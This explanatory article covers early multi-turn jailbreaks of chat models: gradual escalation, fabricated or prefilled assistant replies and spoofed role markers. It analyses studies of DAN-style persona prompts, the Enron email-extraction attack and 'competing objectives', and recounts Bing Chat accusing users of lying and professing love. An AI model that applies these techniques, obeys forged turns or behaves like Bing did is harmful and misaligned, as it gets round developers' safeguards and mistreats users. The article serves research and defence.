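# Early jailbreaks by gradual commitment and fabricated replies, and how AI providers responded

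## How a chat model reads a conversation

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Two early kinds, which people were trying by late 2022 and 2023, rely on earlier messages in the conversation. In gradual escalation, a user makes a series of requests, each going slightly further than what the model has already granted. The other kind uses fabricated replies, which are messages attributed to the assistant that the model never wrote. The companies that sell access to chat models have since changed how they train the models, what they monitor and how much of a conversation their customers can rewrite.

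Both kinds of jailbreak depend on the model keeping no running memory of the conversation, which a chat window hides. For each reply, software gives the model one long text containing the conversation so far, and the model continues that text.

### One text with labels in it

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible token, a word or fragment of a word, is to come next. The program picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), developers commonly start by training the model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of raw internet text. They then train it on a much smaller set of ideal assistant answers, and after that they reward it for the kinds of answers people prefer.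 The later stages change which continuations are likely, but the model still only continues a text.

The context is all the text that a model receives before it writes its next reply. If the reply consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, its probability given the context is a product with one factor per token:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

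The probability of each token depends on the context and on the reply so far. A reply that begins in French will very probably continue in French.

Developers get a conversation out of such a program by putting labels in the text. Hugging Face makes a software library that many developers use to run open models. According to its guide *Chat templates*, an application stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template then turns the list into a single string, with special tokens that mark the message boundaries. The common roles are system, for directives on how the model should act, which usually come first; user, for the person's messages; and assistant, for the model's. A turn is one message from either the user or the assistant.

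Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model. One uses a template that wraps each user message in start and end markers, while the other uses one that puts a speaker label before every message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also add the marker that opens an assistant turn when an answer is due. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, as one would expect of a program that completes documents.

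The markers also indicate how the model should treat the text that follows them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain that the user marker is meant to identify text from outside, which may be hostile and needs a response, while the assistant marker is meant to identify the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Their experiments suggest that models follow this scheme only loosely, since a passage's style influenced which speaker a model represented it as coming from more than its marker did. NIST traces many weaknesses of these systems to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a form field.

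### Who keeps the earlier turns

The model doesn't remember the conversation between replies, so software has to store it and send it again each time. On a chat website, the provider's application does this, and the visitor writes only the user's turns. Developers building their own products use an API, an interface through which a program sends requests to the model and gets replies. The program or person that sends the requests is called the client.

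In many of these APIs, the client stores the conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs one that is "stateless" by default. According to its guide *Using the Messages API*, the developer sends the full conversation history with each request, adding the latest reply and then the next user message. The client can therefore alter the history. "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude," Anthropic writes in the guide, and its sample code includes a greeting that the developer wrote in Claude's place. In a worked example in *Conversation state*, a guide from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the developer writes all three messages of a knock-knock joke: the user's "knock knock", the assistant's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange".

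Developers have ordinary reasons to write or edit old turns. A made-up exchange can show a model the format or tone the developer wants. A very long conversation may exceed the amount of text the model can take in, so the client has to shorten or summarise the beginning. Some APIs also let the client write the first words of the model's next reply, which developers call prefill.

The alternative is server-side history, in which the provider stores the earlier turns and the client cannot rewrite them. With OpenAI, a client can either send the identifier of the previous response along with only its new message, or attach each request to a conversation object that lasts across sessions. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, and items in a conversation object for longer. Anthropic followed on 2 November 2026 with a test version of message threads, which its *Release notes*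 (2026) describe as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Both companies kept the older arrangement available. In October 2026 OpenAI's guide still explained how to manage history by hand, and in December Anthropic's API was still stateless by default.

The model reads just as much of a conversation when the provider stores it as when the client does. OpenAI's billing reflects this, since a client that sends only an identifier and a new message still pays for every earlier token in the chain as input.

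### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model fresh from pre-training will continue nearly any text, including text its developers don't want it to continue. Their main remedy inside the model itself is refusal training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues consider this method strong against openly malicious requests but brittle when the prompt obscures the intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the least energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a holiday celebration or from someone building explosives. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to training focused on the safety of the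 answer, so that the model can help as far as is safe instead of having to choose between full compliance and refusal.

A refusal is a continuation like any other. Training makes "I can't help with that" very probable after certain contexts, but developers have to test how probable it is after contexts unlike those in training. A model that almost always refuses a request in the first message of a conversation may respond differently if the request comes in the tenth, after nine friendly exchanges on related subjects. Gradual escalation also exploits the weakness that Yuan and colleagues identify, because each step on its own shows little of where the series is going.

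NIST classes jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and attacks by sending it messages. This distinguishes it from attacks in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later processes.

### Attack success rates

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often cannot support the comparisons people base on them.

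Much depends on the number of tries. One of their cases is an earlier paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.31 and 0.89. For the first attack the experimenters generated a single output per request. For the second they generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings of the sampling process, and had a scoring model choose the most promising one for the judge. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

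1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 0.98, so a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 would count as an almost certain success.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 requests from another group's study of jailbreaks and sent each one 50 times, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but even taken at face value, so small a margin over plain repetition is weak evidence that the jailbreak works.

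The choice of requests also matters. In the original study, the same 160 requests had succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat with one plain try each. That rate is less alarming than it looks, because some of the requests were mild, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found only one for which a helpful answer clearly would break those rules.

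Finally, judges make mistakes, and they make different ones on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study will report on average is

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

The paper gives an example of two models that both have a true success rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 0.46 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second model is less safe, although the whole difference comes from the judge's errors.

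For attacks that run over several turns, researchers must also decide whether to count a ten-turn conversation as one attempt or ten, and whether to let the attacker go back and rephrase a refused message. For these reasons, a comparison within one paper, with the same requests, judge and number of tries on both sides, is more informative than a comparison of headline figures from two papers.

### One request in three contexts

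Suppose developers have trained a model not to insult users, and a user asks it to call him a jerk. (The request comes from a persuasion experiment published in 2025.) The model might receive this request in any of three contexts.

In context (a), the request for "jerk" has nothing before it. In context (b), the user first asks for something milder, the model answers "You're a goofball", and the user then asks for "jerk". In context (c), the model has never answered anything. The client typed the user's first request and put "You're a goofball" in the assistant's turn, then sent both along with the request for "jerk".

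Write P(jerk | a), P(jerk | b) and P(jerk | c) for the chance that the model complies in each. Someone who tries gradual escalation is betting that P(jerk | b) is greater than P(jerk | a). Nothing in the mechanics guarantees this, and only experiments can settle whether it holds for a given model and request. The relation between (b) and (c) needs no experiment. With client-supplied history, the client sends the earlier turns as plain text in both cases, and the same template converts them into tokens. If the wording is the same, then (b) and (c) are one and the same input, and

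P(jerk | b) = P(jerk | c)

A person in the position of (c) could protest that he never said "You're a goofball." The model has only the text, where those words appear under the assistant's marker. Developers could train a model to treat out-of-character assistant turns as fabricated, but the model would still be relying on the text, so the training would affect a "You're a goofball" that the model had generated in the same way as one that someone had typed in.

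The two routes differ in difficulty. To reach context (b), the user must first get the milder insult from the model, which may refuse. In a hypothetical case where the model grants the mild request 40% of the time and then grants the stronger one 50% of the time, this route succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of conversations. A client that writes the first reply itself skips the first step and succeeds in 50%. It can also write a reply that the model would never have given, and so reach contexts that real exchanges would never produce.

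All of this holds unless the provider keeps a separate record of what the model wrote, such as server-side history. Encrypted reasoning is another such record. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the provider returns that reasoning to the client in encrypted form, and the client sends it back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for some of its 2026 models verifies that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions and messages that produced it. Only a "goofball" that the model actually wrote can carry a valid block. But the check doesn't cover the visible words. Anthropic tells developers that a client may strip the reasoning blocks from the history, or have the API drop them, and the request will still go through, leaving (b) and (c) as the same text again.

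Anyone with a chat window can try to create context (b), because that takes only ordinary user messages. Context (c) requires a client that can write in the assistant's turn.

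## Late 2022 and early 2023: step-by-step persuasion in the chat window

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Most users could type only in the message box, so if they wanted the assistant's turn to contain something that would help with their next request, they had to get the model to write it.

### What users could do with their own messages

Some users asked the model to play a character and confirm that it accepted the role, then made their actual request in the next message. By then, the context already included the model's own reply agreeing to the role. Users also escalated their requests gradually, as in the move from "goofball" to "jerk". This tactic resembles what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request are more likely to grant a larger one.

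ChatGPT's website also let users regenerate the latest answer, or edit an earlier message to start a new branch of the conversation from that point. If the model declines to say "goofball" and the user protests, the refusal stays in the context, and the model continues a text in which the assistant refuses. Editing the original request to reword it avoids this, because the new branch leaves out the refusal.

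Suppose a user plans five steps and the model complies with each with probability 0.6. If the user gives up at the first refusal, all five steps succeed with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the user can try each step up to three times, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and all five succeed with probability 0.936⁵, or about 72%. These numbers are invented, and real tries at the same step are not fully independent, but users who kept trying after a refusal clearly had much better odds.

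Accounts from these months often confuse three different things. A persona prompt, such as the much-copied "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells the model to act as a character without restrictions, usually in one long message. Deliberate step-by-step persuasion follows a plan over several messages, each fairly mild. Drift happens when a long session ends up somewhere nobody planned. These can overlap, since a persona prompt that asks for confirmation already takes two steps, but they call for different defences. A filter that recognises familiar wording may catch a copied persona prompt and miss a series of mild messages, while a limit on session length does not stop a prompt that works in one message.

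### Testing the persona prompts

The best evidence is on persona prompts, because people posted them online and researchers could run them again. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 jailbreak prompts from a website where people shared them. All but two involved some kind of pretence, such as a fictional character or a made-up experiment. The researchers wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited. They sent every combination of prompt and question five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, then judged all 31,200 replies by hand.

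GPT-4 complied in 74.6% of cases with a jailbreak prompt and in 29.0% without one. Both averages include two categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, in which the model answered every question either way. Without those categories the rates are 66% and 5%, so the prompts made more difference than the published averages suggest. GPT-3.5 complied with 87.2% of the jailbreak attempts. The paper's text attributes that figure to GPT-4, but the counts in its tables show that it is for GPT-3.5. These are rates per try, so they aren't inflated by counting the best of many tries. However, they don't describe jailbreak prompts in general, because people had posted these ones as prompts that worked.

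Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. They say the older prompts did worse because OpenAI had noticed them and begun to block them, which pushed users to write new ones. That may be right, but they tested all the versions in the same study, so a prompt that OpenAI had blocked would look the same as one that had never worked well. Their dates don't settle the question, because they list versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 as all created on 25 February 2023.

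The study offers little evidence about persuasion over several messages, because each query put the persona and the question into a single message. The researchers noticed that someone who kept asking the same question without a jailbreak might eventually get an answer, and took this as a sign that the restrictions were weak "in continuous conversation". Their data don't show this, because they asked GPT-4 each plain question five times, which tests how much the replies vary by chance, whereas in a continuing conversation each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

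In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected a larger set of 448 prompts from forums and other sites. They combined these with 161 prohibited requests and tested a sample of the combinations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Between 20% and 29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of prompt. These rates are far below those Liu and colleagues reported, even though Yu and colleagues counted any reply other than a refusal as a success. The prompts, the requests and one of the models were different, so we can't tell from the gap whether the models had become safer.

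Yu and colleagues took a persona prompt that had succeeded on all three models and altered its parts separately to find out what made it work. Renaming the persona made little difference. Removing every statement that the persona had no scruples cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the instruction never to refuse.

### How people devised jailbreaks

Yu and colleagues also observed 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, split evenly into novices and experts by how they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking. Each participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and stop when they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help devise prompts.

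Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the 46 experts asked directly, and the model refused every time. About half the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Most experts imitated prompts they already knew. Novices came up with a wider range of ideas, and some presented the fake story as a way of protecting people. Everyone who did this got at least one detailed answer. The experts did better overall, but many novices also succeeded, and help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

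Persistence worked here too. Yu and colleagues had an AI assistant reword 766 of the participants' failed prompts, test each new version on the model and use the result to guide the next rewording. This got 729 of them to work, while the other 37 still failed after 100 rounds. A person who keeps editing the first message of a chat does much the same thing by hand.

None of this tested gradual escalation, which relies on earlier exchanges to influence later ones. The researchers told participants to limit each query to a single conversation to prevent that influence. The idea came up only in the survey afterwards, when a participant suggested starting with a harmless request and moving gradually towards the prohibited one. Yu and colleagues tried this and report that it "failed halfway when the query became more malicious". They describe their check as limited and don't say how many attempts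 they made, so the result is little more than anecdotal.

The evidence that step-by-step persuasion worked in these months is also mostly anecdotal. It consists of screenshots and users' accounts, and people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a refusal. The best-known account concerns Microsoft's search engine.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft launched a new version of Bing in February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. On 16 February the *New York Times* published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a column by its technology writer, Roose (2023), about a session in which the chatbot had declared its love for him. Five days later, Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had started the conversation after seeing screenshots of people testing the chatbot's limits. The conversation lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000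 words.

According to Fortune (2023), the early exchanges were mild and included a question about whether the chatbot would like to see images. The chatbot also said it had refused other people's requests for jokes about religious or ethnic groups because such jokes were against its rules. Roose then asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the darker side of a personality. The chatbot went from cordial to mistrustful and then professed love, according to a second Fortune report (2023).

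Roose set out to test limits and moved from easy questions to probing ones, so this was partly deliberate persuasion. But he hadn't asked for a declaration of love, and his interviewer at The Ringer called the conversation "unilaterally romantic", so that part looks more like drift. A single transcript also can't show whether the mild opening mattered, because there is no matching session that began with the question about a shadow self.

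Other users got hostile replies without trying to steer the chatbot. In *Fortune*, early testers described the chatbot getting the date wrong and accusing them of lying when they corrected it. Prakash (2023) cites a *Washington Post* exchange in which it claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out, several questions in, to be a journalist.

Microsoft had already described the problem in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the product's first week. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested that this happened because a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't see it. One would expect a program that continues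 a text to pick up the user's tone. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, likewise read Roose's chat log as improvisation.

On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post. It counted a question and its reply as one turn, so a session could hold ten messages. The company again said it was acting because very long sessions can confuse the model. It said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. When a session reached the limit, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context.

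Users complained, and Microsoft began to relax the cap within days. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the company attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" of a kind that internal testing wouldn't typically find. The limits then rose as follows, counted in Microsoft's turns:

| Date in 2023 | Per session | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
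| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15, then 20 | 150, then 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The sources for the later increases in Bing Chat's turn limits are Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

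Microsoft changed the system as it raised the limits. According to gHacks, the model had sometimes confused its own answers with search results and users' questions, and a new tagging system helped it tell them apart. Neowin quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, as saying that a forthcoming revision of the chatbot's instructions was needed before sessions could be longer. By June, Microsoft allowed 30 questions per conversation, twice the 15 at which it had first reported trouble. It also let people resume conversations that had reached the old limit, so by then it was evidently relying on more than the cap.

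### What a cap can and cannot stop

A cap of five exchanges rules out the long sessions in which Bing had misbehaved, whether or not the user intended it. Anyone attempting gradual escalation has to take fewer, larger steps, which are easier for the model to recognise and refuse. But the cap also prevents other users from having long conversations, which is why Microsoft came under pressure to raise it.

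The cap does not protect against persona prompts. Liu and colleagues got their results with single messages, and a version that asks for confirmation needs only two. The cap also does not stop a short escalation if three well-chosen requests are enough, because it allows five.

The daily limit instead restricts how often someone can retry a prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, someone with 50 tries a day has a 39% chance of at least one success. With the 300 that Microsoft allowed from June, the chance is 95%.

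Microsoft's account of the product's safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), last updated in April, discusses the cap under "conversational drift", not as a defence against jailbreaks. It lists other measures against harmful content and misuse, including classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies, and standing instructions to the model. Microsoft also tested for harmful content across whole conversations. A program simulated the user, following templates written by experts, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts according to guidelines that Microsoft had checked against human judgements.

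Clearing the context at the end of a session removed everything the model had agreed to, but the user still had the conversation on screen and could paste as much of it as the message box allowed into a new session. The assistant's earlier lines would then reach the model as part of a message labeled as the user's.

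## 2023: the chat API lets clients write the assistant's replies

On 1 March 2023, while Microsoft was still raising Bing's turn limits, OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT. Developers could now send the model a whole conversation, including assistant replies they had written themselves.

### From a single string to a list of messages

According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, GPT models had traditionally taken unstructured text as input. Instead, GPT‑3.5 Turbo took a list of messages, which OpenAI's software converted into Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatML as an early attempt to standardise how software formats messages.

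The thread *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* on OpenAI's developer forum includes a request from launch day. The developer's system message told the model to turn any question it couldn't answer into a search query with a fixed label in front. The request also contained two assistant turns, a greeting and a correctly labelled query. OpenAI counted 125 tokens in the request, but the developer got 201 by pasting all of it into a token counter, presumably because the brackets and field names never reach the model.

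The launch also made large experiments easier. OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. It had stopped reviewing customers' applications before they went live, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible.

Anthropic's early API took a single string. The developer started each turn on a new line with "Human:" or "Assistant:" and left the final "Assistant:" empty for Claude to continue, according to an Anthropic guide to the later format. The API checked that the string began with a human turn, ended with an assistant turn and stayed under about 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Legacy API*. None of these checks tested who had written the assistant turns in between.

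The labels were ordinary text, which worried some developers. Willison (2023) wrote in his blog post *22nd November 2023* that Anthropic's instructions gave him "some pretty serious prompt injection red flags" because they relied on joining strings together with special phrases. If an application pasted a customer's message into the string unchecked, the customer could start an assistant turn by typing the assistant's label on a new line. Willison still gave Anthropic credit for honesty, since OpenAI also joins everything into one stream behind its list of messages. OpenAI, however, joins the messages with special tokens.

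Anthropic later adopted a list of messages too. It deprecated the old text format, but its API reference still included the format in 2026, with an example for one of that year's models.

### Why developers write the assistant's turns

The most common reason for clients to write the assistant's replies is to show the model what a good answer looks like. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, suggests including a series of example messages between user and assistant, a technique known as few-shot learning. A company that wants its chatbot to sort complaints into five categories could write three complaints, each followed by an assistant turn containing only the right category. The model will then probably answer a fourth complaint the same way. Written instructions can do this too, but examples are often shorter and leave less to interpretation.

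Another reason is to continue a saved conversation. When a customer returns to a support chat, the application loads the old messages from its own database and sends them again. This confused some developers at first. In *Role : assistant in client.chat.completions.create*, a forum user quotes OpenAI's guide as saying that assistant messages store earlier responses, and asks whether developers can therefore retrieve those responses through the assistant role. They can't, because those messages contain only what the client puts in them.

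Developers also use assistant turns to control the format of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends prefill, in which the developer writes the start of the reply. If the reply starts with an opening curly bracket, Claude skips the introduction and goes straight to structured data that a program can read. A character's name in square brackets helps Claude stay in role during a long story. Jailbreakers later used prefill as well.

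Developers also use prewritten replies to test models. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models better answers the sixth message of a conversation. The models would word their earlier replies differently, so by the sixth message each would be answering a different conversation. The developer can avoid this by giving both models the same earlier turns and asking each only for the last reply.

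To the provider, all of these uses look the same as a forgery, because the client submits the text in the same assistant field.

### Who can write what

The interfaces available in 2023 differed in how much of the conversation they let a person write. A playground is a web page where developers try out requests without writing code. Anthropic's *Upgrading to the Messages API*, for example, describes a playground with separate fields for the system prompt and the user's turn. In a raw completion interface, the client sends a single string. A self-hosted model runs on the operator's own machines.

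| Interface | System instructions | User turns | Earlier assistant turns | Role markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat website | Provider | User | Model; the user can ask for another version | Provider |
| Playground | Developer | Developer | Model; also the developer, if the page has a field for it | Provider |
| Chat API with client-supplied history | Client | Client | Client, which may copy the model's replies or write its own | Provider |
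| Raw completion | Client | Client | Client | Client, as part of the string |
| Self-hosted model | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

People who use an app built on a chat API can usually write only the user's turns, like visitors to a chat website. The app's developer, who is the API client, controls the rest. An operator who hosts a model has more control than any API client, because they can edit or bypass the template that adds the markers, which is a short piece of code in the model's configuration files. Some providers have since limited what API clients can write, but they cannot impose such limits on a model that someone else is running.

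### Pasted transcripts and reserved markers

A visitor to a chat website can still type an imaginary conversation, such as one in which an assistant says "You're a goofball", and then ask in the same message to be called a "jerk". The whole script would be inside the user's turn, as lines pasted from an old Bing session would be.

This makes the forgery weaker. Users often paste scripts, emails and chat logs into their messages, usually for the model to summarise or correct, so a script in which an assistant insults someone is poor evidence that the model itself has just done so.

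*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested a persona prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site on GPT-4, with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with none of the requests when the persona prompt was in the user's message, but with 53% when it was the system prompt. This shows that the same words can have a very different effect under another label, though the experiment didn't measure the effect of putting them in an assistant turn.

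The role label is useful only if users cannot type it, so developers reserve certain tokens as markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the chat template can insert these tokens. If a user types the same characters, the software converts them into several ordinary text tokens. A model could then identify the speaker reliably by finding the most recent reserved marker and reading the role name next to it.

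Models don't follow this rule strictly. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reserved tokens matter. The researchers hid instructions between forged markers in the output of a tool, which is another program that the model consults. In one condition, the markers reached the model as reserved tokens. In another, the same characters reached it as ordinary text. Splitting the markers into ordinary text tokens makes the input longer, so they also ran a control that kept the reserved tokens but split some ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens.

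Compared with that control, ordinary text lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four families of open models. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the gap was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn by reasoning about the text. When the researchers suppressed the written reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points. So the reserved tokens had a large effect, but the visible wording could produce much of the same effect.

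Edelman and colleagues found that typed imitations could still fool recent commercial models. They placed a fake user message, surrounded by imitation markers, in a tool's output. In everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, every model carried out the injected task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that models also judge who is speaking by the style of the text and by anything that looks like a message boundary. These clues nearly always agree with the reserved tokens in ordinary training conversations, so training gives a model little reason to rely on the tokens alone.

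Both studies concern tool outputs that impersonate a user or a system message, so their rates don't apply directly to a user who imitates the assistant. Ye and colleagues also put text in the model's own voice inside the markers for tool output. The models they examined were even more likely to judge the source of this text by its style than they were with text that sounded like a user. A pasted transcript that quotes the model's real earlier answers might therefore be more convincing than an invented one.

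The protection reserved markers provide also depends on how an operator sets up the software. Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM, a common program for running open models, converts marker text inside a tool result into the real reserved token. The usual remedy is a setting that treats such text as ordinary characters, but in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations they found among popular chat models, that setting missed the markers that surround tool output.

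Reserved markers don't stop an API client from fabricating a reply, even when they work perfectly. The client submits the fabricated text in the assistant field, and the provider's software surrounds it with genuine markers.

### Li and colleagues write the model's acceptance

An early published use of this came in April 2023, when Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, tested whether ChatGPT would reveal personal information from its training data. They asked it for the email addresses of named people, using a public collection of about half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They chose 88 frequently occurring addresses, all at Enron's domain, and 100 infrequent ones at other domains, and collected another 50 addresses of computer science academics from university websites.

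The researchers asked each question in three ways. In the first, they asked it directly. In the second, they sent a jailbreak prompt telling the model to enter a special mode, kept the model's own reply, and then asked the question. In the third, they sent the same jailbreak prompt but wrote the reply themselves, using a fixed text in which the assistant confirmed that the mode was on. They also added a sentence to the question inviting the model to guess at random if it didn't know the address or had ethical objections.

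The table gives the number of replies that contained an address, followed by the number in which the address was correct.

| Condition | 88 frequent Enron addresses | 100 infrequent addresses | 50 academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0, of which 0 correct | 1, of which 0 correct | 1, of which 0 correct |
| Jailbreak prompt and the model's own reply | 46, of which 26 correct | 50, of which 0 correct | 10, of which 2 correct |
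| Jailbreak prompt, fabricated acceptance and invitation to guess | 85, of which 37 correct | 97, of which 0 correct | 48, of which 2 correct |

Li and colleagues conclude that their method undermines ChatGPT's "morality". When they used both the fabricated acceptance and the invitation to guess, nearly every reply contained an address. But this final condition differs from the middle one in both of these ways, so we can't tell from the results how much of the increase came from the fabricated reply. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the fabricated acceptance without the invitation, and the invitation after the model's own reply.

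The pattern of answers suggests that the invitation to guess mattered. Among the frequent addresses, 57% of those the model gave after its own reply were correct, compared with 44% in the last condition, where it answered 39 more questions and got 11 more right. For the academics, it gave 38 more addresses in the last condition but no more correct ones. One would expect this from a model that had been told to guess. The researchers attribute part of the effect to the invitation, observing that ChatGPT was willing to guess even though it refused to answer such questions on ethical grounds.

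The increase from 26 to 37 correct addresses could also be due to chance. If the two conditions were equally effective, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats them as independent samples. The increase from 46 to 85 answers is far too large to attribute to chance.

The fabricated reply helps mainly when the model would have refused the jailbreak prompt or hedged. If the model had already accepted fully, replacing its reply with another acceptance would change little. Li and colleagues say they devised the fabricated reply because ChatGPT occasionally still refused after a jailbreak prompt.

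Repeated tries also produced more correct addresses. The direct question produced none with one try per person, but with five tries it produced the correct address for 7 of the 88 people. Five tries raised the total to 54 with the model's own reply and to 70 with the fabricated one. When the researchers took the most frequent of the five answers for each person in the fabricated condition, 52 were correct.

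The model may also have produced some correct addresses without memorising them. Li and colleagues point out that the frequent Enron addresses mostly consist of the first name, a full stop and the last name, followed by the company's domain. A model that knows this pattern can construct many of them from the name alone. The infrequent addresses didn't follow the pattern, and all 97 answers the model gave for them were wrong. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on this group if success means that the model stopped refusing, but it never revealed private information.

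The researchers ran the ChatGPT tests with a script that sent the earlier turns through the API. Microsoft's new Bing was available only through a web page, so they typed their questions by hand and started a new session for each one. Bing gave the correct address for 47 of the 50 academics when asked directly, without a jailbreak, probably because it could look them up through its search engine.

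### The "competing objectives" explanation

Wei and colleagues proposed a general explanation for why jailbreaks like these work, which they called "competing objectives". A jailbreak can set the aims of a model's training against each other, so that refusing would conflict with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions or predicting text.

The main example is a prompt that asks the model to start its answer with a harmless, enthusiastic sentence. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence, which then becomes part of the text it continues. In the model's original training text, people rarely agree cheerfully to do something and then refuse in the next line, so its training to predict text now favours an answer.

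They trace the conflict to the way developers train chat models. OpenAI had published its method for InstructGPT, on which, according to Wei and colleagues, it based GPT-4. In simplified form, that method rewards a model according to

reward for a good answer − β × (departure from the original model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The developers choose β and γ. The last two terms help the model keep what it learned from ordinary text, but they also preserve its tendency to continue in the way it began. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger would not resolve this conflict if the objective stayed the same.

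To test the explanation, they used the 32 harmful requests they had adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests. It complied with 22% (seven requests) when they asked it to begin with the enthusiastic opening, but only 6% (two requests) when they asked it to begin with "Hello!" instead. This supports the view that the effect depends on the content of the opening and not only on obeying an instruction about how to begin. However, the comparison rests on very few cases.

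In another test, which gave clearer results, the researchers told the models to follow rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies. GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests under these rules, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 16%. Neither complied with any when the researchers reversed the rules. However, the enthusiastic opening never worked on Claude.

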